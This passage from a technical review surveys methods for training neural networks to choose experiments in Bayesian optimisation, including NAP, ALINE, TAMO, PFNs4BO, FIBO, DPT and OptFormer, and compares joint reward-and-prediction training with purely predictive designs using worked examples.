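J is the expected reward over a rollout. The reward at each trial is the best outcome found so far, discounted as in MetaBO, so raising J is equivalent to lowering regret. L is the predictive log-likelihood, the usual training signal for a neural process. To compute it, Maraval and colleagues randomly split the stored data from a training task into revealed and hidden outcomes. They set λ to 1.

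L is computed on random splits rather than the network's own rollouts because the selector's trials cluster around the best inputs as it improves, and the network would be trained less and less on predicting outcomes elsewhere. The selector therefore doesn't affect the data used for L, but training it can still change the predictions, because the gradients of both J and L update the network's weights.

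Even with λ = 1, the relative strength of the two terms depends on the units used to record outcomes. Recording every outcome in units ten times smaller makes J ten times larger but shifts L only by a constant. Unless the training program rescales the rewards, the reward gradient then has ten times as much influence on the shared weights. Maraval and colleagues did not tune λ or any other setting.

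Training used PPO for 2,000 rounds, each with 60 rollouts of 24 trials, for a total of almost three million simulated trials. It took about ten hours on four graphics cards. Maraval and colleagues still used a GP to prepare the data when a training task had few stored results, fitting it to those results and drawing extra artificial datasets from it.

### Why reward alone trains it badly

MetaBO's selector receives a mean and a standard deviation for every candidate and only has to learn how to use them. NAP also has to learn to predict results for untried inputs from past trials. When it is trained on J alone, its only training signal is how well whole runs turned out. Maraval and colleagues report that their early attempts led to "very unstable training with minimal learning".

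They attribute this partly to the known difficulty of training transformers with reinforcement learning and partly to the reward, which changes only when a trial beats all the earlier ones. At first the selector chooses at random. Each of the first t outcomes is then equally likely to be the largest, so trial t sets a new best with probability 1/t. The expected number of new bests in T trials is the T-th harmonic number:

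H(T) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T

For the 24 trials in NAP's rollouts, the sum is about 3.8. The first trial always counts as a new best, so fewer than three of these are real improvements. Longer runs add little because the sum grows only with the logarithm of T. For 48 trials, it would be about 4.5. This assumes that no two outcomes are equal and that the selector never repeats a trial. Maraval and colleagues prove the result by counting permutations.

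The reward changes only when a trial beats the best result so far, and better choices do not make that happen more often. A perfect selector would find the best input on its first trial, and the reward would never change after that. Predictions provide much denser feedback, because a random split that hides 100 outcomes gives the network 100 targets from a single dataset.

The harmonic number measures how often the reward changes, which is not quite the same as how much the network can learn from it. A run that stalls at a poor outcome has a low total reward, and PPO makes the choices that led to it less likely. The argument therefore explains why the signal is weak, but proving that training on reward alone must fail would require comparing trained networks.

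### Removing one training signal at a time

Maraval and colleagues made this comparison in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The task was to choose values for six hyperparameters of XGBoost, a widely used learning program. They had results for 1,000 settings on each of 48 classification problems, which they split into 20 for training, 13 for validation and 15 for testing. The four variants differ in their training signals.

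| Variant | Training on predictions | Weights that rewards change | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | Throughout | The whole network | Trained |
| NAP-RL | None | The whole network | Trained |
| PreNAP | Beforehand | Only the acquisition part; the rest stays frozen | Trained |
| NP-EI | The only training | None | Expected improvement |

NAP reached lower regret than each of the other three over ten runs. Removing L, as NAP-RL does, made the choices worse, which supports the argument about weak rewards. The comparison with PreNAP tests joint training more directly, because PreNAP also learns to predict and has a trained selector, but rewards cannot alter its predictions. Letting the reward gradient reach the shared layers therefore seems to have improved the choices.

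The test covers only the hyperparameters of one learning program and compares only λ = 0 with λ = 1. Freezing most of the network also leaves PreNAP with far fewer weights that can adapt to selection, so NAP's advantage may come from its extra trainable capacity rather than from predictions better suited to selection. A selector with its own full transformer, working from a frozen predictor, would separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

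### NAP against a network trained only to predict

The main experiments compare NAP with NP-EI on four larger problems. Both networks have the same base architecture and training data, so the weaknesses of GPs cannot explain any difference between them. Every run started from five random trials.

| Problem | What one trial evaluates | Training tasks | Test tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (HPO-B benchmark) | A setting for a classification program | Datasets in six search spaces, with a separate network for each | Other datasets in the same six spaces | 5 |
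| Solver tuning | 135 settings of SCIP, a program for mixed-integer optimisation | 103 problems | 42 problems | 10 |
| Antibody design | A chain of 11 amino acids, scored by simulated binding energy | 109 antigens | 32 antigens | 10 |
| Circuit design | A sequence of 20 simplification steps, scored by circuit size and delay | 30 circuits | 9 circuits | 10 |

NAP had lower average regret than NP-EI on all four problems. It also beat MetaBO and ordinary Bayesian optimisation with a GP and expected improvement. On HPO-B, it roughly matched OptFormer, a much larger transformer, after 100 trials. On solver tuning, it reached low regret about ten times faster than a GP with a deep kernel trained on past tasks. Maraval and colleagues describe its lead on circuits as significant, but they measured it on only nine test circuits.

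These experiments are good evidence for NAP as a complete system, but they do not isolate the effect of the reward gradient on prediction. NP-EI lacks that gradient, but it also chooses experiments with a formula that ignores the remaining budget, so a better rule applied to its predictions might close much of the performance gap. Only the PreNAP comparison separates the effect of the rule from that of the training, and Maraval and colleagues ran it only on the XGBoost task.

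The test tasks also came from the same families as the training tasks. According to *α-PFN*, NAP and MetaBO both assume access to such a family. NAP needs a new network for every search space, so a laboratory that changes which quantities it varies has to train again. MetaBO's failures outside its training range suggest that NAP also needs to be tested outside its own range before use.

NAP's speed is rarely a reason to choose it. One trial of the solver took two hours, and a complete run took 25 days. Over that run, choosing the trials took three seconds of computing with NAP, two seconds with NP-EI, 30 seconds with MetaBO, and almost ten minutes with the GP and expected improvement. When trials are this slow, the joint model is worth using only if it needs fewer of them.

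### Rewards from the model's own predictions

*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses joint training to select experiments that improve its estimates, rather than to find the highest outcome. The user can choose to improve predictions at certain inputs or estimates of certain parameters. One transformer has an inference head, which gives the estimates, and an acquisition head, which gives each candidate experiment a probability of being selected.

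For predictions, the reward for trial t is the average, over a set of target inputs x*, of

log q(y* | x*, Dₜ) − log q(y* | x*, Dₜ₋₁)

where q is the model's own predicted density, y* is the true outcome at x*, and Dₜ is the data after t trials. A trial earns a positive reward if it raises the density that the model gives to the truth.

For example, the true outcome at a target might be 0.5, while the model first predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After a useful trial, it predicts 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The log-density at 0.5 rises from −1.04 to 0.23, which gives a reward of about 1.27. If the model instead became confident in the wrong answer, predicting 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reward would be about −10. Because the model's probabilities are scored against the simulator's true outcomes, unjustified confidence does not raise the reward on average.

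Huang and colleagues prove that their acquisition objective is a lower bound on the true expected gain in information. The shortfall equals the average divergence between the model's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones. A poor predictor therefore gives the selector a poor training signal. To avoid this at the start, they begin with a warm-up that trains ALINE only to predict, using randomly chosen experiments.

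After the warm-up, ALINE trains on the sum of a prediction loss and a policy loss. The inference and policy heads sit on the same embedding layers and the same three transformer layers, although the two networks have separate sets of weights in the equations. Training updates the whole model on the summed loss, so the reward gradient changes layers that the predictions depend on.

It is less clear whether the policy loss also trains the inference head's final layers. The reward is computed from q, so the gradient of the policy loss could in principle flow through the reward into those layers. Standard policy-gradient methods prevent this by treating the reward as a fixed number. Huang and colleagues do not mention a step that blocks the gradient, but developers can check their public code.

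The selector also affects the predictor through the data it collects. ALINE computes its prediction loss on datasets that its own policy collects, whereas NAP uses random splits. This trains ALINE's predictor on the kind of data it will receive in use, but may make it less accurate on data collected in another way, such as a laboratory's old records, even if the developer blocks every reward gradient.

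The experiments included a control similar to NP-EI, called ACE-US, which has the same kind of transformer and inference head as ALINE but always tries the most uncertain candidate. On functions like those in training, ALINE's prediction error was comparable to that of the best GP methods. ALINE beat all its competitors, including ACE-US, on three of four benchmark functions outside the training set. ALINE and ACE-US both did worse on another function whose outcomes went beyond the range seen in training.

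In a test of finding a hidden signal source, ALINE reached an information score of 8.91, compared with 7.70 for the best earlier trained policy and 5.17 for random choices. On a model of consumer preferences, it scored 14.37, slightly below the earlier policy's 14.60. That policy took three times as long to train as ALINE on the first task and five times as long on the second.

Huang and colleagues also tested ALINE on a simulated psychology experiment that estimates how well a person detects a stimulus. When the goal was to estimate the detection threshold, ALINE chose stimuli close to its current estimate of the threshold. When the goal was to estimate how often the person guesses or slips, the same network chose extreme stimuli, for which a wrong answer is more likely to be random. Its choices therefore depend on what the user wants to know as well as on the model's predictions.

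### A joint model for several objectives

*In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhang, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) extended joint training to problems with conflicting objectives, such as high effectiveness and low toxicity in a drug. No single input is best for every objective, so the paper's model, TAMO, searches for the Pareto frontier, the set of inputs that no other input beats on every objective.

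TAMO's reward uses the hypervolume, which is the volume of the region of outcomes that the results so far match or exceed. Suppose two trials score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.9) on two objectives whose worst values are zero. They cover an area of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the true frontier covers 0.80, the reward is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6. Dividing by the best possible area keeps the reward between 0 and 1 whatever the units, which avoids the scaling problem in NAP's objective.

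As in ALINE, two heads share one transformer, and training begins with a warm-up on predictions alone. Zhang and colleagues then compute the prediction loss and the reinforcement-learning loss on different datasets and add them for a single update, giving the prediction loss a weight of 1. Using different datasets prevents information about rewards from leaking through the prediction task, but the reward gradient still reaches the shared layers.

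TAMO also removes one of NAP's main restrictions by letting one network work on problems with different numbers of input dimensions and objectives. It embeds each dimension and each objective separately and then averages the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues trained it on artificial functions drawn from GPs. They report that it proposed experiments 50 to 1,000 times faster than the alternatives, with results of equal or better quality under tight budgets.

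### When a selector can learn without rewards

Maraval and colleagues used reinforcement learning because nobody can label the best next trial on a real problem. Geminiani and Klein (2026), in *IQS-BO*, point out that this label is available for artificial functions, because a developer who draws a function from a prior can evaluate it at every candidate and see which is best. They therefore treat choosing a trial as a classification task and train a transformer to predict the probability that each candidate is the best in the list.

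This training uses no reward gradient. Geminiani and Klein report that the network matched or outperformed GP-based optimisation and several other transformers on problems with 3 to 200 inputs. They did not compare it with NAP or TAMO, so it is not known how the two approaches compare. Like expected improvement, the label does not account for later trials, whereas a reward summed over a whole rollout does.

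### Calibration under joint training

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, its 90 per cent intervals should contain the outcome about 90 per cent of the time. Users who rely on a joint model's predictions to decide when to stop or whether a trial is safe need to know whether reward training has distorted those predictions.

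The risk depends on how the design connects prediction to choice. Iwata's fixed rule uses the GP's mean and variance directly. If overstating uncertainty leads to better trials, reward training will favour it, and after the initial fit there is no likelihood term to counteract this. More data and a larger network would not remove this conflict between accurate prediction and higher reward.

ALINE and TAMO have separate heads for prediction and acquisition, and the acquisition head uses the shared layers but not the predicted means and variances. A large enough network could therefore give both exact predictions and excellent choices. In practice, the two tasks compete for a limited number of shared weights, which could make the predictions worse. The reward gradient could instead make them better by improving features that both tasks need. Maraval and colleagues expected joint training to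 make NAP's predictions more accurate.

The published results for Iwata's kernel, NAP and ALINE include no calibration test. Iwata measured regret, as did Maraval and colleagues. Huang and colleagues came closest to testing calibration by reporting prediction errors, the log-probability of the true parameters and bounds on the information gained. Prediction error ignores the model's stated uncertainty. Log-probability reflects both accuracy and calibration, so a model can score well even if its intervals are somewhat too narrow.

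ALINE's comparison with ACE-US does not settle the question either, because each system predicted from data it had chosen itself. ALINE's lower errors may come from better experiments rather than a better predictor. To isolate the effect of reward training, a developer would have to give both models the same data.

Testing whether reward training has made the joint model overconfident takes little extra work. The developer trains a second copy without the reward term, gives both models the same held-out datasets, and counts how many outcomes fall inside each model's 90 per cent intervals. With 1,000 independent outcomes, a calibrated model should capture about 900, give or take 20. A count of 850 for the joint model and 900 for the copy would show that reward training had caused overconfidence. The test should include datasets from the joint model's own rollouts, especially the inputs it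 chose, because a selector may favour candidates whose outcomes the network overestimates.

A developer who cannot accept that risk can freeze the predictor before training the selector, as in PreNAP. Training the selector then cannot change the predictor's output for a given dataset. One version of IQS-BO also does this with a prior-data fitted network, and its selector takes the frozen network's internal states and a summary of its predictions as input. In the XGBoost ablation, freezing the predictor led to higher regret.

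## Getting selections from a model trained only to predict

A developer can also leave rewards out of training. NP-EI, for example, applied the expected improvement formula to a network's predictions. Other designs need no such formula because they train a network to predict something that can serve directly as a choice, such as which candidate is best or what another optimiser would try next.

In all of these designs, the training loss scores the network's output as a prediction, but the surrounding program uses that output as an action. The loss does not measure the action's consequences.

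### A fixed rule on top of a prediction network

*PFNs4BO* (Müller, Feurer and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Gaussian process with a prior-data fitted network but kept a fixed rule for choosing experiments. The network was trained only on data from artificial functions, as in the earlier work on these networks.

For each candidate, the network returns a histogram of possible outcomes, so the expected improvement is a short sum. Suppose the best result so far is 1.0, and the network gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of an outcome below 1.0, a 20 per cent chance of one between 1.0 and 1.2, and a 10 per cent chance of one between 1.2 and 1.6. The average improvement is 0.1 in the middle bin and 0.4 in the top bin, so the expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.06. A GP could not represent such a lopsided distribution, because its predictions are always normal.

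To choose an experiment, the program scores many random inputs and then adjusts the highest-scoring ones by gradient ascent. It uses the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so the ascent changes the proposed experiment but not the model's weights.

Developers encode their assumptions in the artificial functions. The more successful of the two main priors imitates HEBO, a leading optimiser, by drawing functions from GPs with random smoothness, scale and noise. It also makes 30 per cent of the inputs irrelevant, because many settings in real tuning problems have no effect. In another version, users can specify a region where they expect the optimum and how confident they are.

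On 1,000 artificial problems with ten inputs, the network did better than a GP with fitted hyperparameters on 171, did worse on 169, and tied on 660. Müller and colleagues then ran 50 trials on each of 105 real tuning tasks. With the HEBO-style prior, the network beat HEBO and the other methods tested on the HPO-B benchmark. It also beat HEBO at tuning large neural networks, and hints about the optimum improved its results there further. On a third benchmark, Bayesmark, it matched HEBO or did slightly worse when both used standard starting points.

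The network predicts less well when the data are very unlikely under its prior, which is a smaller problem for GPs. According to *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024), the released model accepts at most 18 design variables and a single objective.

This network receives no reward gradient, but optimisation results still influenced the choice of network. Müller and colleagues chose the settings of each prior by random search on seven validation search spaces, keeping those with the best average rank. Anyone who claims that a selector was trained without rewards should say whether it was tuned this way.

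Müller and colleagues trained a similar network to predict an acquisition score directly. The score was the knowledge gradient, the amount by which one more trial is expected to raise the highest predicted mean, which normally takes many simulated outcomes to compute. The resulting selector beat expected improvement on four low-dimensional search spaces.

### A classifier whose output is the score

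Song, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A General Recipe for Likelihood-free Bayesian Optimization*, skip the predicted distribution. They train a classifier on the results so far and use its output as the acquisition score. They call the method likelihood-free because the classifier does not assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

After each trial, the program sets a threshold τ that about a third of the results exceed. It then fits a classifier, whose output C(x) lies between 0 and 1, to maximise the average over all trials of

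u(y) log C(x) + log(1 − C(x)), with u(y) = max(y − τ, 0)

A trial below the threshold has zero weight in the first term, and a trial above it has a weight proportional to its margin over the threshold. The program scores each candidate by the odds C(x) / (1 − C(x)) and tries the highest-scoring one.

To see why these odds recover expected improvement, take a single input x and let U be the average of u(y) over the outcomes that x can produce. The classifier has only one output for x, so the quantity to maximise there is U log C + log(1 − C). Its slope is

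U/C − 1/(1 − C)

which is zero when C / (1 − C) = U. But U is the average amount by which the outcome exceeds τ, with any shortfall counted as zero. This is the definition of expected improvement, with τ in place of the best result so far.

Suppose τ is 1.0. One input gives 1.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half, so U is 0.2 and the best value of C is 1/6. Another input always gives 1.1, so U is 0.1 and the best value of C is 1/11. The program picks the first. If every success had a weight of 1, U would be the chance of beating the threshold, 0.5 for the first input and 1 for the second, and the program would pick the second. The earlier method BORE weights successes equally. Song and colleagues prove that it matches probability of improvement, although its developers had linked it to expected improvement.

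The equivalence holds in the limit of unlimited data, when the only uncertainty left is noise in the outcomes. Early in a run, expected improvement is useful mainly because it accounts for uncertainty due to missing data, which the classifier doesn't explicitly estimate. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their score can be overconfident and lead to too little exploration. They also have to keep τ below the best result, since otherwise no trial would count as a success.

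The first term of the loss resembles a reward signal, because a trial's margin multiplies log C(x) just as the reward multiplies an action's log-probability in a basic policy-gradient method. The second term holds the output at the odds that match the expected improvement, whereas a policy gradient would keep pushing towards certainty on the best action. The loss also gives a trial no credit for better results later in the run.

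Song and colleagues tested the method on tuning neural networks for four datasets and choosing network architectures for three image collections, with 100 runs of each. The method had the lowest regret on six of the seven problems, and an older optimiser, SMAC, was slightly better on the seventh. It also beat BORE with almost every combination of classifier and dataset. A GP with expected improvement did poorly, but they ran it with the software's default settings.

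*MALIBO* (2023) extends the approach to learn from earlier problems. It combines a classifier trained across related tasks with Thompson sampling, to allow for uncertainty about the new task. A gradient-boosting model corrects the predictions when the new task is unlike the earlier ones. The method outperformed its competitors on various benchmarks and handled tasks whose outcomes had different scales and noise levels. Its prior over tasks has a single peak, which may not suit a varied family of tasks. *Informing Acquisition Functions via Foundation Models for Molecular Discovery* (2025) estimates acquisition functions directly in the search for new molecules.

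Expected improvement may not be the best quantity to learn. When Song and colleagues raised each margin to the power of 1.5, which favours large gains more strongly, regret fell further on both problems they tried. Geminiani and Klein's IQS-BO network predicts which candidate is best. They also trained a version that predicts how much each candidate would improve on the best result, but it explored for too long, and the original finished with lower regret in about 85 per cent of paired runs.

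### Sampling the predicted location of the optimum

Thompson sampling draws one function from the surrogate's posterior and tries the input where that function peaks. It therefore tries each input with the posterior probability that the input is the best one. If a network predicts a distribution over the optimum's location, the program can sample a location from that distribution instead of drawing a function.

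Sutter, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling*, built a network called FIBO that works this way. They drew functions from a GP prior, located each function's peak numerically and recorded its outcomes at random inputs. The network receives the recorded trials, and training raises the probability it gives to the true peak. Many functions fit the same few trials but peak in different places. Sutter and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each location is the peak among those functions, which is the distribution Thompson sampling draws from. Their result is much like the one for prior-data fitted networks.

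For example, suppose there are three candidates. Among the functions that fit the trials so far, the first is best in 60 per cent, the second in 30 per cent and the third in 10 per cent. The average loss reaches its minimum of 0.90 when the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it gave 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the loss would be 1.00, so training discourages overconfidence. The program then picks the next candidate to try at random with the predicted probabilities, which change once the result of that trial is known.

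In the earlier example, candidate A had the higher mean and candidate B the larger standard deviation. If their outcomes are independent, A has about a 65 per cent chance of being better. Thompson sampling would try A about 65 per cent of the time and B about 35 per cent, whereas expected improvement always picks B.

Sutter and colleagues ran 200 trials on each problem. The table shows what share of the gap between the best starting result and the optimum each method closed when it proposed ten trials at a time.

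| Method | Functions from FIBO's prior | Standard test functions | Chemistry tasks | Seconds to propose trials (chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP with expected improvement | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 11.6 |
| PFNs4BO | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 53.7 |
| FIBO | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

FIBO is much faster because it neither refits a model nor searches for the highest score. It did not find better inputs than the GP in these tests, so it is mainly useful when a laboratory runs many quick trials in parallel.

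A program that samples the optimum's location may keep returning to a good input it has already found, since that input may well be the optimum. Chang, Loka and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference*, avoid this with a network, the Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE), that predicts both the location and the value of the optimum. The program first samples an optimal value better than any result so far, then samples a location given that value. This variant of Thompson sampling assumes that improvement is still possible.

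Chang and colleagues compared ACE with GPs on several benchmark functions. The sampling version often did worse than a version that used ACE's predictions in a fixed rule called max-value entropy search, which picks the trial likely to reveal the most about the optimal value. That second version often performed as well as a GP using the same rule. Sampling improved significantly when the user gave a rough guess of the optimum's location, which ACE can use without retraining.

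*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict the best action for a task from a record of that task's states, actions and rewards. The rewards are inputs, like the outcomes given to a GP, and are not part of the loss. The developer must know the best action for each training task or find it with a slower algorithm.

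In one test, DPT chose repeatedly among five options with noisy payoffs. Its weights stayed the same throughout, and only the code that turned its output probabilities into an action changed. When DPT had to decide from a fixed record, the code took the most probable action, and DPT matched Thompson sampling and beat a rule that picks the option with the highest average payoff. When DPT collected its own data, the code sampled an action from the probabilities instead, and DPT explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, although its training included no reward for exploration.

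The original DPT still has rewards in its input. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) replaces them with preferences, so the network never observes a reward in training or in use. It still generalised well to new tasks, but this version also trains on labels that give the best action.

With IQS-BO, the program always tries the candidate it scores as most likely to be the best on the list, instead of sampling one. If the list holds only A and B, A is more likely to be best. If it held A and five independent candidates like B, A's chance of being best would fall to about 13 per cent and each of the others would have about 17 per cent, so a rule using the exact probabilities would switch to one of them. IQS-BO cannot switch, because it scores each candidate without information about the others. Geminiani and Klein report that it nevertheless comes close to the exact probabilities in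 practice.

How the program builds its list of candidates also affects performance. IQS-BO normally includes candidates close to the best results so far. When Geminiani and Klein replaced these with evenly spread points, final regret was higher in 84 to 88 per cent of paired runs.

They also tested the selector separately from the surrogate. On ten problems with three inputs, they kept the GP and candidate lists the same and replaced the network with each of six standard acquisition functions. The network beat all six, except that it tied with the upper confidence bound when runs began with few observations. This is good evidence that a selector can improve on fixed rules without a reward gradient, at least on small problems. With few observations, many unexplored candidates could be the best, so the network explores. As results accumulate, the probability concentrates near the best results.

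### Imitating recorded optimisers

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one case of training a network to predict an expert's actions. DPT's expert has access to the best action from the start, whereas OptFormer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022 for tuning hyperparameters, learns from ordinary optimisers that had to search for it.

The developer collects records of past optimisation runs, each a sequence of chosen inputs and their outcomes, and trains a transformer to predict the next entry in each record. On a new problem, the program gives the transformer the run so far, carries out a trial with the input it predicts next, adds the outcome to the sequence and repeats. *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization on Heterogeneous Search Spaces* (2023) notes that OptFormer was trained on millions of such runs. Müller and colleagues point out that OptFormer also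 receives descriptions, such as the names of the settings and of the measure to optimise.

The predicted probabilities describe what the recorded optimisers would do. Suppose 70 per cent of the records come from an optimiser that uses expected improvement and 30 per cent from one that picks the highest predicted mean. Given a choice between A and B, the first picks B and the second picks A. If the run so far gives no evidence of which optimiser produced it, the best prediction is 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A, even though A has a 65 per cent chance of being the better candidate.

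An imitator therefore reproduces both the skill of the optimisers in its training data and the objectives they pursued. If they explored too little, an imitator that predicts them accurately will too. If they favoured quick gains, so will the imitator, even though its loss doesn't include that objective. Rewards can also influence it indirectly. Algorithm distillation, a related method that Lee and colleagues describe, trains a transformer on the recorded actions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. No reward gradient reaches the transformer, but rewards shaped the behaviour that it learns to predict. Anyone checking such a design needs to find out how the recorded optimisers were made, as well as read the loss function.

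DPT depends less on the quality of the recorded choices because it is trained to predict the best action, regardless of which action was recorded. On problems with a hidden linear structure, it matched a specialised algorithm even when its training records came from an algorithm that ignored the structure.

OptFormer performed about as well as NAP on HPO-B, which shows that a model trained to imitate optimisers can be a capable optimiser itself. ZeroShotOpt, a 2025 transformer that also learns from the runs of existing algorithms, was competitive in Geminiani and Klein's tests when few observations were available, but IQS-BO usually reached lower regret by the end of longer runs.

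The main practical obstacle is getting enough records of complete optimisation runs. A laboratory may have plenty of measurements but few such runs, and would then have to simulate them. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) offers public training data for hyperparameter optimisation. *GRPOformer* (2025) uses group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method, so it is not trained only to predict.

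### When a prediction becomes an action

During training, the answers that FIBO and DPT give do not affect the data they receive next. In use, each answer determines a trial, and the result becomes part of the next input. Lee and colleagues list this difference as a possible source of error, because the data DPT collects may differ from its training data.

An exact Bayesian calculation would not have this problem, because if each choice depends only on earlier results, the way the trials were chosen provides no further information about the function. A trained network only approximates that calculation, and the approximation may be poor for unfamiliar patterns of trials. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on evenly spread inputs predicted less accurately from uneven ones. In their own experiments, much longer training removed the problem. As with a joint model,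 a developer can check for it on datasets from the selector's runs.

The models also differ in what they predict. FIBO and IQS-BO predict which candidate on the list is best. That is a fact about the objective function, and trying a candidate does not change it, so later trials can show that the prediction was wrong. OptFormer predicts what an optimiser will do next, and its prediction becomes true once the program carries out the predicted move. A disappointing outcome then shows that the move was poor, but not that the prediction was inaccurate. To measure accuracy, the developer has to compare OptFormer's predictions with recorded runs that the network did not produce.

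## Judging a design by its structure: what the selector sees, how far it plans, what it seeks

Whether a design is an agent or a predictor with a rule attached might depend on its structure, regardless of how it was trained. The deciding feature could be how much information the selector receives, how many trials ahead it plans, or whether it seeks good outcomes or only information.

### What a complete summary of the data contains

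A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical description of acting without knowing the full situation. Each action can change a hidden state, earns a reward and produces an observation that gives some evidence about that state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra applied techniques from operations research to such problems in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). It is common to keep a probability distribution over the possible states, called the belief, and to update it after each action and observation, typically with Bayes' rule (*Bayesian Optimized Monte Carlo Planning*, 2020).

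The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that knowing the full history as well would not improve the choice of action. The best policy can therefore be written as a function from beliefs to actions.

*Fully Distributed Bayesian Optimization with Stochastic Policies* (2019) describes Bayesian optimisation with the objective function as the hidden state, a trial as an action, its outcome as the observation, and the surrogate's posterior distribution over functions as the belief. *Rollout Algorithms and Approximate Dynamic Programming for Bayesian Optimization and Sequential Estimation* (2022) notes that a GP updates this posterior exactly.

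A GP's posterior consists of a mean at every input and a covariance between every pair of inputs. An input's variance is its covariance with itself, so a selector that receives only a mean and a standard deviation for each candidate has no information about how the candidates' outcomes are related.

Suppose two trials remain, the best result so far is 0, and twelve candidates all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Candidate C has a correlation of 0.8 with each of ten others, while D is independent of all the others. Expected improvement gives C and D the same score, 0.40. Any rule that receives only the mean and standard deviation must also score them equally.

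C is nevertheless the better first trial. If it returns 1.0, the mean of each of its ten neighbours rises to 0.8 and their standard deviations fall to 0.6, so one of them is a good choice for the last trial. If C returns −1.0, its neighbours look poor and the experimenter can try D instead. Trying D changes no other prediction. The expected best result is about 0.70 if C is tried first and 0.68 if D is. The gap is small here because only one trial is left to use C's result.

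The selector loses this information because it scores candidates one at a time. With noise-free trials and a typical kernel, the variance is zero only at inputs already tried, and the mean there equals the outcome. Given the kernel and the complete curves of means and variances, one could therefore reconstruct the data and then compute every covariance. Volpp and colleagues define MetaBO's state as these two complete curves, but their network receives only one point of each curve at a time. Hsieh and colleagues state that the list of past trials fully captures the state. They replaced it with four numbers per candidate because the list grows with every trial, and a network of this type needs a fixed-size input.

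### When the missing history changes the right answer

The loss can be more serious with several objectives. Hung, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *BOFormer* that two runs can give a selector identical inputs for a candidate that is worth much more in one run than in the other. They measure progress by hypervolume, as in TAMO.

Suppose two runs have each completed three trials on two objectives, where the worst value of each is zero. In both runs, one trial scored (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9). The third trial scored (0.1, 0.1) in the first run and (0.6, 0.6) in the second. The surrogate now predicts (0.5, 0.5) for a new candidate, with little uncertainty. In the first run, this candidate would add 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the area covered. In the second, it would add nothing, because (0.6, 0.6) is already better on both objectives. The candidate's predicted means and standard deviations,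 the trial number and the best value of each objective are the same in both runs. A network that receives only these inputs has to give the candidate the same score in both, and more training can't change that.

Hung and colleagues address this with BOFormer, a transformer that also receives a record of the earlier trials. For each trial, the record holds the predicted means and standard deviations, the best values at the time, the reward and an estimated Q-value. This is fuller than FSAF's input, but it is not a complete belief because it leaves out the trials' locations and the correlations between candidates.

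BOFormer covered more hypervolume than a multi-objective version of FSAF on all seven synthetic problems, although it was the best method on only three. On five sets of hyperparameter problems from 3D image reconstruction, the two were almost level, and FSAF was slightly ahead on one. The history that FSAF lacks therefore seems to matter a great deal on some problems and hardly at all on others. In a separate test, versions of BOFormer with a longer history did better than one with no history. History alone is not enough, however, since a similar transformer that received it without the Q-values did worse than BOFormer on every problem.

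Hung and colleagues call the issue "much milder" for a single objective, because a candidate with a high outcome is good whatever came before it. The example of C and D shows that some loss remains.

What the selector sees is a poor basis for separating predictors from agents. That test would put NAP and ALINE, which receive every past trial, on the agent side and group MetaBO with expected improvement on the other. It would also count the knowledge gradient as an agent, because this fixed formula needs the covariances to measure how one trial would shift predictions elsewhere, yet it would exclude MetaBO, which has a trained policy. Partial information also limits how well a system can pursue a goal without removing the goal. POMDPs are studied because robots and other machines have to act on incomplete observations.

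A narrow interface is still useful in practice because a developer can run a selector with four numerical inputs on a fine grid of input values and map nearly everything it might do. Nobody can do this for a transformer that takes a whole dataset as input.

### Designing estimation and control apart

In control theory, the separation principle applies to linear systems with Gaussian noise and a penalty that grows with the square of the error. The best controller for such a system combines a filter that estimates the hidden state with a feedback rule that acts on the estimate as if it were exact, and engineers can design the two independently. The principle holds because the controller's actions don't affect how accurate later estimates will be.

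In Bayesian optimisation, each trial determines where the surrogate becomes more certain. Dual control deals with problems like this, in which an action both affects the result and provides information. In such problems, a rule that treats the current estimate as exact can fail badly.

For example, suppose that an operator chooses a setting u and a machine returns b × u, where b is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is an output of 1, and the cost is the squared error. The expected cost of one step is

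½(1 − u)² + ½(1 + u)² = 1 + u²

so the best single step is u = 0, at a cost of 1. This setting reveals nothing about b, so a rule that considers one step at a time will choose it again, and two steps cost 2. A small test with u = 0.1 costs 1.01 on average but shows the sign of b. The operator can then hit the target exactly, and the total for two steps is 1.01.

A weaker kind of separation always holds. Because the belief is sufficient, the best policy for any budget can be built from an estimator that computes the belief and a selector that acts on it. The estimator needs no information about the selector's goal, but the selector must account for how each trial will change the belief. The stronger principle would have let the selector's designers ignore this effect.

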